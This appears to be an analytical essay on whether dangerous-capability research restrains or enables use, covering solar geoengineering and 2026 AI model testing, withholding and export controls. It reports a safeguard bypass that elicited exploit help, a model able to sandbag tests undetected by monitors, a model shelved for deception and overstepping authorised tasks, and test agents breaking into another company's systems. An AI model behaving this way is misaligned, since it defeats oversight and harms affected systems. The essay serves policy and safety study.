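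It is more plausible that weak public research gives companies more influence, because officials have fewer independent experts to consult. Yet several university scientists criticised Stardust's papers within days. Keith thought its method of dispersing particles was still a few orders of magnitude short of what practical use requires. Ali Akherati of Reflective pointed out that sulphuric acid already in the stratosphere would coat the particles, which might then behave much like the sulphate droplets they are meant to improve on. The critics found these weaknesses without an outdoor experiment, but only after Stardust published its papers, which it could have delayed for longer.

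Mexico's ban led Make Sunsets, a private company, to leave for the United States, but no public research was involved.

### Whether findings have restrained anyone

People involved in SRM have changed their designs because of research findings. Stardust's founders rejected sulphates partly because these can damage the ozone layer and cause breathing problems. They also had a commercial reason, since a new particle is easier to patent than a gas that volcanoes emit. Keith thinks they made the wrong choice, because scientists have studied sulphates for decades and know much less about the alternatives.

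Stardust's own laboratory work included tests of calcium carbonate, the material that SCoPEx planned to release. Ozone loss speeds up when chlorine compounds react on the surface of particles. In one of the company's papers, calcium carbonate took up about 10,000 times as much hydrogen chloride as amorphous silica did, at the concentrations found in the stratosphere. The researchers concluded that silica could do substantially less harm to ozone. Bodansky and Parker hoped SCoPEx would provide this kind of warning, but this one comes from a company whose main product is silica. Stardust still plans to use calcium carbonate, sealed inside a silica shell, much as Plowshare's engineers responded to the problem of fallout with cleaner explosives.

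Computer models have produced discouraging results about SRM for years, but research has continued. An international model comparison project that began in 2011 predicted that SRM could not control temperature and rainfall at the same time. It has since led to 170 papers, and held its sixteenth workshop in March 2026. Continuing is reasonable for a modelling project, whose purpose is to find such problems, but it shows that a bad result about side effects rarely ends the research.

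Experts also draw opposite conclusions from the evidence. *Monthly Solar Geoengineering Updates (May'2026)* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the UN Environment Programme published a working paper stating that current science does not support SRM as viable. Four months later, a leading scientist argued that SRM had no "showstopper" risks and deserved serious consideration, according to *Solar geoengineering has no ‘showstopper’ risks, scientist tells New York panel* (2026).

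The clearest case of a finding that restrained a project is the Arctic Ice Project, an American non-profit that wanted to spread hollow glass beads on sea ice to reflect sunlight. It ended its research in 2025 after tests suggested that the beads might harm the Arctic food chain. It also gave other reasons, including difficulty raising money and widespread distrust of geoengineering, so the test results may not have been enough by themselves. But without those results, the project would have had a better case to put to donors, and nobody outside it had shown that the beads were dangerous. The research probably lowered the already small chance that anyone would use this method.

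ARIA's experiments should provide a better test of Hulme's slippery slope, because its teams have to publish their results whether or not they are favourable. The British cloud-brightening team will begin with bursts of seawater spray that last five to ten minutes. ARIA says larger experiments can follow only if these prove successful and safe. If the first results are poor and the work continues anyway, that will be stronger evidence for a slippery slope than the return of British funding was.

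## What developers and governments did after tests found dangerous AI abilities

Some AI developers have committed in writing to add safeguards, limit access or delay release if a model crosses a capability threshold. This should make it harder to explain away a bad result, the way Livermore's scientists explained away the clay shale in Panama. It works only if the company does what it promised and leaves the threshold in place.

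OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. OpenAI may not release a model that reaches High until the company has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must also protect it during development. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or carry out a new kind of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. A group of OpenAI's leaders recommends safeguards, top management can accept or reject their advice, and a board committee oversees these decisions. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, first published in 2024, has similar thresholds, called critical capability levels.

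Anthropic has weakened its promise to pause. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company's first policy, in 2023, committed it to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level of ability. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) separates what the company plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says the company cannot commit to following the recommendations on its own. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, which is the problem of the outsider who ignores the findings.

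### How AI differs from the earlier technologies

An AI model, unlike a nuclear canal or a mirror bacterium, usually exists before anyone tests it for dangerous abilities, so testing adds little to what it can do. Its developer may not have sought those abilities. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, increasingly sees hacking ability emerge as a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy.

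Testing can have a large deterring effect, however, because companies normally sell the models they have paid to train. If a company would release an untested model 95% of the time, a bad test result could remove most of that chance. Plowshare's bad results could have little such effect because use was already very unlikely. AI release resembles case B in the worked model, where use was the default.

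The company that tests a model is often the one selling it. Outside bodies also test models, but companies usually decide what to do with the results, which are becoming harder to interpret. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview says the model reached the top of many of the company's most objective tests, so the company had to rely more on trends and staff opinions. A seller can more easily reach a convenient conclusion when the evidence is a matter of judgement.

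A developer can sell a model to the public with its hacking abilities blocked and give security specialists the same model with fewer restrictions. In 2026 this became the usual compromise between releasing a model and withholding it.

| Model | Outcome in 2026 | How long the restraint lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Withheld from the public | Nine weeks, until Anthropic released a public model of the same class |
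| Claude Fable 5 | Released with limits, then withdrawn under a government order | 19 days off the market |
| GPT-5.6 | Released to a small group first | 12 days until reported approval for a wide launch |
| GPT-6 Astra | Delayed, then released with limits | Four weeks from first warning to release |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Withheld | A successor came out in November |
| Claude Mythos 5.2, tested for biological risk | Terms unchanged by the test | None |

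### Withholding Claude Mythos Preview

Early in training, Anthropic saw signs that Mythos Preview would be unusually capable. It spent 24 hours reviewing the model's behaviour before giving staff wide access on 24 February. Further tests showed that the model could independently find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. On 7 April the company announced that it would not release the model to the public.

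Tests by the British government's AI Security Institute supported the claim that this model was different. The institute found that the model was the first to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model.

According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, the model was available to launch partners including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. Anthropic restricted them to cybersecurity work and promised up to $100 million in credits towards the cost. It later extended the project to about 150 more organisations. Hundreds of companies and agencies could eventually have been using a model that Anthropic considered too risky to sell openly, though Anthropic had chosen all of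 them.

The test results probably changed Anthropic's decision about releasing the model. The company says it withheld the model largely because of its hacking skills, and it had never published a system card, its standard safety report, for a model it was not putting on general sale. The announcement was also good publicity for the model's abilities, but Anthropic gave up ordinary sales by withholding it.

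Anthropic's decision did not stem from its scaling policy, according to a footnote in the system card. The policy's four thresholds cover known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, sabotage by AI systems, and the automation of research, but not hacking by a person who misuses a model. Anthropic acted on the finding even though its rules did not require it to. This is reassuring about its judgement in April, but it is little evidence of whether its rules would restrain it.

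On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its first model of this class for the public, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). The same day, it released Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to trusted partners. The preceding nine weeks had given Anthropic time to strengthen its defences, and in the last month it doubled the number of people working on them. Anthropic limited access to the less restricted models for longer, and according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*, only vetted organisations still had access at version 5.1.

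### The June order and the limited start of GPT-5.6

President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June that set up a voluntary system for the government to examine advanced models, and said that nothing in it created a licensing requirement. Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, barring foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone.

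Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the order followed a report by researchers at Amazon. They had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to demonstrate how to exploit one. This tested the model's safeguards more than its abilities. When Anthropic repeated the work, every model it tried, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. If that is right, attackers could still get the same help elsewhere after Fable 5 was withdrawn.

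The administration emphasised Anthropic's conduct. In *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026), a senior official said the company's response to the concerns had damaged the government's trust. The two sides had been fighting since February over Anthropic's dealings with the Pentagon, so the government might have phoned a different developer rather than issuing an order.

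Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupts more harmless programming work. It also promised the government earlier access to future models. The government let some American organisations resume using Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 became available again the next day. The test result had changed the government's decision for only 19 days. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), an article in Foreign Policy In Focus, argues that the order was hard to sustain while comparable abilities were available elsewhere.

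OpenAI had planned an open launch for GPT-5.6. After it showed the government what the models could do, officials asked it to start with a small group of partners whose names it had given them, and it did so on 26 June. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called this "bad news". RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes a company statement saying that such a process should not become "the long-term default". On 8 July the government reportedly approved a broad launch.

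OpenAI delayed the release because the government asked it to, and OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic. OpenAI's own framework allowed release with safeguards, because the company had rated GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in the series, as High in cybersecurity and not Critical. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the export controls implicitly threatened every developer and left the system voluntary in name only.

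Nobody outside the process can tell what evidence would have led officials to a different answer. The administration had still not published its framework by 13 October, and Conner (2026) noted in the Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions* that it was unclear even which models the framework covered. The canal commission's minutes eventually showed why its members had turned against nuclear digging. Without similar records, outsiders cannot tell whether a government is responding to dangerous findings or favouring some companies over others.

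### A "Critical" rating and a release four weeks later

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model it was still developing. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company had reached this conclusion the night before. OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. This was a cautious use of the Critical threshold, because the company did not wait for proof that Astra had reached it.

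The effect of this result is hard to separate from that of an accident shortly before, when AI agents taking a hacking test for OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved. Like Plowshare's Sedan test, the hacking test caused some of the harm it was meant to measure.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives both the accident and Astra's results as reasons for slowing down. The company stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. A later statement ties the two-week pause to the accident, so OpenAI would probably have paused whatever Astra's score. Because of Astra's result, OpenAI also began to monitor every use of the model that involved software tools, not just training and tests. It estimated that its monitoring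 added about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed GPT-6 Astra's Critical rating on 1 September. The model had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. In Irregular's outside evaluation, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 39% of the hard challenges, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none in the most difficult category.

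Two days later OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to the public, having made it much more likely to refuse harmful requests. When testers tried to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, it refused 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI used other filters as a backup. At first only a small group of testers could use its most advanced hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted the limits would block some legitimate defensive work. It had partly made up for this in August by giving vetted defenders a less restricted version of GPT-5.6, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

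The highest rating in OpenAI's framework therefore changed the terms of release and delayed it, though some of the four weeks would have passed anyway. It didn't stop the release, but the framework requires only safeguards for a Critical rating, not abandonment. Like the 2020 commission on gene editing, it sets out what people must do before they go ahead.

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, which had crossed no threshold for hacking, while OpenAI released a model that had crossed its highest. This is a reason not to put much faith in thresholds. Better safeguards may explain the difference. By September both companies had spent months building them, and Anthropic had already released a Mythos-class model to the public.

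OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that when researchers told Astra to deliberately do badly on a test, it could do so without their monitors detecting it. There is no sign that Astra did this unasked, and its tests found plenty of dangerous ability. But if a future model did this unasked, it would appear to be below a threshold it had crossed, and nothing would trigger the safeguards.

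### What followed the British test

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November and gave it the same Critical rating. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published by Britain's AI Security Institute on 1 December, gives results for both models on the institute's hardest simulated network. This network had stronger security than the one Mythos Preview had beaten in April, and its designers had not deliberately left a way in. Both models broke into it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards and the network had no active defenders, so the results don't show what an ordinary customer could make the models do.

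GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for three months by then, so the test came too late to affect its release, but it could still help potential victims prepare. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience immediately. If they do, the research will have reduced the harm from AI hacking without deterring anyone from releasing or using a model. Asking only whether research deters or enables use misses this benefit, which may be the main one when a technology is already on the market.

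### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

Between those two releases, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026, because the model fell short in alignment tests, Reuters reported that September. These tests measure whether a model behaves as its developer intends, not how much it can do. According to The Wall Street Journal, GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised.

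This is the clearest case in 2026 of a test stopping a particular model, because there was a planned date and a stated reason. Both safety and sales favored stopping it. Customers have no use for deception, and it weakens the safeguards, which depend partly on the model refusing harmful requests and respecting limits. By contrast, a developer wants to keep hacking ability and control who uses it, because it comes from the same skills that make a model good at programming.

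OpenAI held back one version, not the whole line of models. It released GPT-6.2 Astra to the public within about two months of the news that its predecessor had failed. This resembles a car maker holding back a model with bad brakes more than a government giving up a weapon. If OpenAI fixed the fault, the outcome is good and is what a company would hope for from testing.

### Judgements about biological weapons

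Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic scientific training to make known kinds of weapon. The higher one concerns new weapons that could do at least as much harm as Covid-19.

In April, Anthropic said it was hard to be confident whether Mythos Preview had reached the lower threshold, and applied the safeguards anyway. It judged that the model had not reached the higher one, partly because the biology PhDs who used it in a trial all produced plans with critical flaws. But Anthropic conceded that on a "very literal reading" of its own policy, this model and many others already gave the "significant help" described in the higher threshold. It said it would probably change the wording.

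Anthropic changed the wording of its threshold on 26 May, two weeks before it released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. By July the policy described a model that could replace one of a small number of world-leading specialists, a much more demanding standard than significant help. The company had announced the change in advance, and the new wording may well express what it had meant all along. Still, a threshold gives outsiders little assurance if a company can change it after its models have arguably crossed it.

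Two later judgements had no visible effect on release. In September Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower threshold, for which it already had safeguards. In November it decided that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed but doubted that such tests would give warning of a sudden jump in ability. Anthropic might still have released the model if it had crossed the higher threshold, because under the policy it would respond by applying strong safeguards to more kinds of request and advising policymakers on the most worrying threats.

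*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomised trial that Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, provides the most direct evidence about ordinary people. In the trial, 153 novices attempted biology tasks in a real laboratory. Help from AI models available in mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks. This is better evidence than a written exam, because a model can answer questions about laboratory work without being able to teach someone to do it.

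The models may still have helped. Suppose the trial had two equal groups and 10% of the people without AI finished. About 22% of those with AI would have had to finish for the difference to be statistically significant, so the trial might have missed even a doubling of the success rate. The models were also several generations old by the end of 2026. A trial in a real laboratory takes months to run and report, so its findings will usually describe models that developers have already replaced.

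Two months after the trial's reassuring result appeared, Anthropic still put strong biological safeguards on Mythos Preview, a far more capable model than any in the trial. That was sensible, but it means the trial had little chance of changing a release decision in either direction. A worse result would have strengthened the case for safeguards that Anthropic already used.

### How long one developer's restraint can matter

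Within weeks of Anthropic's announcement in April, the British institute found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about as good at hacking as Mythos Preview. It was the second model to complete the simulated attack on the small company network. Anthropic kept its own model from the public for nine weeks, but the ability stopped being scarce before that period ended.

Models that anyone can download also limit what restraint can achieve, because their developers can't withdraw them or control who uses them. In 2025 these models were 6 to 10 months behind the best models at hacking tasks. The AI Security Institute has since measured a smaller gap, but it warned that this result does not predict whether downloadable models will match the more recent gains by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. If they do, a company that permanently withholds a model may delay public access to similar abilities by less than a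 year.

How much a delay helps depends on what people do with it. Anthropic said in April that Mythos Preview had already found thousands of unknown flaws in important software. Attackers could no longer use any flaw that people repaired before rival models spread, even after the restrictions ended. A few weeks' delay would achieve much less against biological weapons, because a new vaccine takes far longer to develop and distribute than a software update.

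## Whether tests of dangerous AI abilities become targets

Testing a finished model adds little to what it can do, but a developer that can score hacking ability can also use the score to guide the training of its next model. Tests could raise dangerous abilities in four ways:

- Developers train models on the tests, or on similar tasks.
- They reuse test environments, such as simulated company networks, for training.
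- High scores attract customers and armed forces, whose money pays for further development.
- Published results spur rivals to catch up.

A commenter in an Effective Altruism Forum discussion, *Is benchmarking AI capabilities positive EV*, doubted that any test result would cause alarm. The commenter expected tests to speed up AI development slightly by giving companies clear targets, better tools for measuring progress and a way to attract investment.

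These incentives differ by ability. A company can sell a model that finds software flaws and can use one that speeds up its own AI research, so it has commercial reasons to improve both abilities. It has little commercial reason to make a model better at helping people build biological weapons, because hardly any paying customers want that help.

### Training for the test

Training a model on a test's answers raises its score but may not raise its ability, while training on similar problems can raise both. Only a gain in ability enables the technology's use. Leaked answers can even make a developer more cautious, because they make a model look more dangerous than it is.

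The best published example of training for hacking tests is *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Amazon and Monash University. They turned 658 exercises from hacking competitions into a training environment, then measured their models on three public hacking tests. Scores rose by up to 9.9 percentage points in the first version of the paper and 11.6 in the conference version. The researchers had removed three exercises that overlapped with the tests, so the gain probably reflects skill more than leaked answers.

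One of those three tests was Cybench, on which Anthropic's Mythos Preview later scored 100%. Researchers have therefore used a test of dangerous ability to show that their training worked. But many people were already working on automated security, and the researchers could have trained the same models without Cybench.

There is less evidence that leading companies train for such tests. Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* reports that Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to hack, and that the skill came from general improvements in programming, reasoning and autonomy. If so, hacking tests contributed little to the strongest hacking model of early 2026. But this is Anthropic's own account, and general programming training could have included a lot of security work.

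OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* on 3 September 2026 and amended it six days later to clarify which alignment tests it had built after training the model. Those tests measure behaviour rather than dangerous abilities, but the amendment shows how hard it can be for readers to tell whether a test was independent of training.

There is no solid evidence that a developer has used a test of dangerous biological abilities to make a model better at weapons work. Some tests serve the opposite purpose. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) notes that researchers use one set of questions about hazardous knowledge to check whether they have removed that knowledge from a model. *BioTIER* (2026) introduces a test of whether models refuse dangerous biological requests, and a developer who trains a model to do well on such a test is doing what its designers want.

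### How answers leak

Contamination occurs when a model gets information about a test's answers without using the ability the test is meant to measure. *Benchmark Contamination*, an online summary of part of Anthropic's Mythos Preview system card, explains that this is hard to prevent because public tests draw on open-source code, scientific papers and university exams, and some of this material gets through the company's filters. On one programming test, Anthropic had a model compare each answer with the official solution and look for signs of memorisation.

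Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in a paper also called *Benchmark Contamination*, distinguish five kinds:

- The training data contains the test questions, perhaps reworded.
- It contains the material from which somebody wrote the questions, such as a public report of a software flaw.
- It contains the outcome that the model is supposed to predict.
- The questions are new, but they follow a pattern that the model has seen many times.
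- The model finds the answer during the test, for example on the web.

Keeping the questions secret prevents only the first kind. Hacking tests are especially vulnerable to the second, because they are often based on flaws that experts have already documented. The fifth can happen by accident. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an American government body, discovered that models had found a Cybench solution left in a configuration file.

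Angulo and colleagues also had two outside coders read 41 documents from AI developers and researchers who write tests. None addressed all five kinds of contamination. The coders often disagreed about how to classify what they read, so the audit is better evidence that reporting is patchy than of how patchy it is.

### Test environments as training grounds

A simulated computer network with a clear goal can be used to test an AI or to train it, since both need a task whose success a computer can check. Turing, a company that sells to AI developers, advertises the same set of security tasks for both purposes. It offers 50 tasks and says it can make 30 new ones a week, but names no buyers.

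Bugcrowd, a security company, sells environments in which AI developers can train models on real software with flaws. SiliconANGLE's *Bugcrowd launches reinforcement learning environments* (2026) reports that developers of language models were already using them in May 2026. This shows that there is a market for environments where models can practice hacking, but not that these environments came from tests of dangerous abilities.

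The best evidence that model training and tests of dangerous abilities share a source is an archive of hacking exercises at Arizona State University. Zhuo and colleagues used it to train models, and CAISI apparently drew on it for the 285 challenges in its hacking test. However, the archive already existed to teach human students, so CAISI's test did not create the training material. Nobody has shown that the two sets of exercises overlap.

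There is no solid public evidence that a leading developer has trained a model on its own or a government's tests of dangerous abilities. Companies publish little about their training data, so outsiders would probably not find out if one had.

### Danger scores as publicity

Some test results attract attention. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* says engineers and businesspeople keep reposting a chart by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. The chart shows the length of software tasks that AI can complete, and a Google DeepMind engineer called it "many people's first introduction to the case that AI will be a big deal".

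Mythos Preview is the main case in which finding that a model was dangerous attracted customers. The organisations that Anthropic selected to use the model wanted it because it could find flaws, which they learned from the tests. But they might have learned this by trying the model themselves.

Companies that build tests also use them in their marketing. A brochure by the security firm SpecterOps (2026) quotes Britain's AI Security Institute thanking the firm for designing the simulated networks used in the institute's hacking research. Such firms are part of a research community that benefits when governments and developers want harder tests, whatever the results.

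There is no solid public evidence that an armed force has bought a model because of its score on a test of dangerous abilities. Armed forces might well want a model that hacks better than rival models, but that motive is much weaker evidence than a procurement document citing such a score would be.

### Whether results spur rivals

Developers compare their models with published scores. The Chinese developer of GLM-5.2 placed it between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in programming, although CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a programming test it could not have been trained on. This shows that companies want to look competitive, but they have the same motive to score well on ordinary programming tests as on tests of dangerous abilities.

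The timing of rival hacking models is poor evidence that published test results spur their development. The day after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview's results, Axios' *The wildest things Anthropic's Mythos pulled off in testing* (2026) reported that OpenAI was already finalising a similar model for a small group of companies, so OpenAI must have started work on it before the announcement.

It is also hard to tell how quickly rivals catch up. Early comparisons put OpenAI's GPT-5.5 level with Mythos Preview. The research group Epoch AI explains in *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* that some testers had used an early version of Mythos, and that many tests were too easy to separate the two models. The version that Anthropic gave its partners was much better at turning flaws into working attacks.

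Anthropic let METR study how much AI was speeding up its research, then removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic* (2026), the company wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This suggests that detailed findings matter more to rivals than a headline score, but a company also has ordinary commercial reasons for secrecy.

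### Scores rise almost everywhere

Rising scores on a test of dangerous abilities are weak evidence that the test caused the rise, because AI has improved at almost everything that people measure. For example, scores have also risen steeply on Humanity's Last Exam, which tests very hard questions from many academic subjects rather than dangerous abilities. The best score was 8% when Phan and colleagues introduced the exam in early 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 74.2% with tools. Developers compete on this exam too, so it does not show how fast scores rise when developers aren't trying to raise them.

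METR's chart uses a measure called a time horizon, which is the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. Testers measure length by timing skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year.

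The trend in AI time horizons is more certain than the individual horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler allowed for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks, and the doubling time changed by less than 10%. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that a tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A sudden jump in a time horizon may therefore reflect the choice of tasks more than a burst of progress.

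One likely cause of the general rise is reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and a program rewards its successes. It works best when a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that several measures of AI capability began rising faster at about the time developers released the first reasoning models in 2024, but warned that progress might have sped up less on work that is harder to check. METR's newer results are consistent with that warning. When models designed tests for AI, METR's staff judged none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

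Hacking is easy to check because an attack either reaches its goal or does not. The success rate of OpenAI's models on hacking exercises rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% that November, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI outlines safeguards as AI cyber capabilities advance*. The rise could come from treating the exercises as a target, or from better programming and longer reasoning. Test designers and the people who train models both prefer tasks that a computer can mark, so one would expect fast progress on tests of dangerous abilities even if developers ignored those tests.

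### Comparisons that could separate the causes

Comparing scores on public and private tests of the same ability can reveal training specific to the public one. Suppose a new model scores 40 points higher than its predecessor on a public hacking test but only 15 points higher on an equally difficult private one. The other 25 points probably come from leaked answers or narrow practice. If both scores rise by 40, the improvement is probably real, but its cause is still unknown because practice on similar tasks would raise both scores.

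CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, shows how easily such a comparison can mislead. The model appeared about two months behind the leading American models on tests that DeepSeek had chosen, but was about eight months behind on CAISI's tests. The scores below come from two programming tests.

| Model | SWE-Bench Verified (public) | PortBench (unpublished) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 81% | 78% |
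| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79% | 60% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 74% | 44% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 73% | 41% |

DeepSeek trailed GPT-5.5 by 7 points on the public test and by 34 on the unpublished one, PortBench, which could mean that DeepSeek was trained for the public test. But GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller OpenAI model, shows almost the same pattern. PortBench, which tests whether models can rewrite programs in another language, may be better at separating strong models from weaker ones. A fair comparison would require splitting one test's questions in half at random before either half was published.

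Researchers could find out whether publishing a test speeds up progress by comparing the tested skill with another that is as valuable and as easy to check. Suppose hacking and database repair both improve by 2 points a month. After somebody publishes a hacking test, hacking improves by 5 points a month and database repair by 4. Publication would then explain about 1 point of hacking's monthly gain, since database repair also sped up by 2 points a month.

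Comparing progress on tested and untested abilities could mislead, because people tend to write tests for abilities they expect to improve soon. A testing organisation could avoid this problem by writing tests for 20 harmless skills and publishing a random 10. A year later, it could test AI systems on all 20 skills with new questions. Faster progress on the published 10 would show that tests can become targets, without anyone publishing a dangerous task. Developers might respond differently to tests of dangerous abilities, though, because a high score can lead to restrictions as well as attract customers.

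### What to publish and what to withhold

The case for testing is strongest if dangerous abilities develop whether or not anyone tests for them. If Mythos Preview learned to hack as a by-product of learning to program, then without hacking tests it would still have had the ability, but defenders would have lost the warning that gave them time to prepare. On these assumptions, testing does little to enable dangerous uses and could have a large benefit.

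That argument does not require anyone to publish the test itself. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, says that publishing a test lets outsiders check whether it is good and suggest improvements, and lets other companies adopt it. But the questions may contain dangerous information, especially in biology, and their answers may end up in the training data of later models. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) adds that methods for drawing more dangerous abilities out of a model may be too sensitive to share, even where developers have a common interest in better tests.

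The post proposes sharing tests privately with governments, other developers and outside evaluators, and publishing a small, roughly random sample. Withholding the rest of the questions makes them harder to train on or reuse, but it doesn't stop a high score from attracting customers or spurring rivals, who need only the result.

Developers and governments already use several compromises. According to *BioTIER*, most leading companies run their own unpublished biology tests. CAISI keeps PortBench private, and Britain's AI Security Institute has built harder hacking tests since 2023 as models improved. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI built an internal test for GPT-6 Astra from recently disclosed software flaws because public tests might be contaminated. Anthropic has entered Claude in live hacking competitions, where the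 challenges are new to every competitor.

New tasks also help when models become too capable for existing tests, which secrecy cannot prevent. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* looked at eight developers and found that models had quickly reached the top of the public biology tests. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) cites a Stanford report's warning that tests meant to last for years now last for months. Developers have nothing to aim at in a test that every new model passes, but defenders also get no warning from it.

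Secrecy makes the results harder to trust. A company that writes, runs and marks its own private test can make it too easy or too hard without anyone noticing. METR's agreement with Anthropic dealt with part of this problem. Anthropic could remove confidential evidence, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed it and say whether METR's conclusions depended on it. Readers still could not check the missing evidence themselves.
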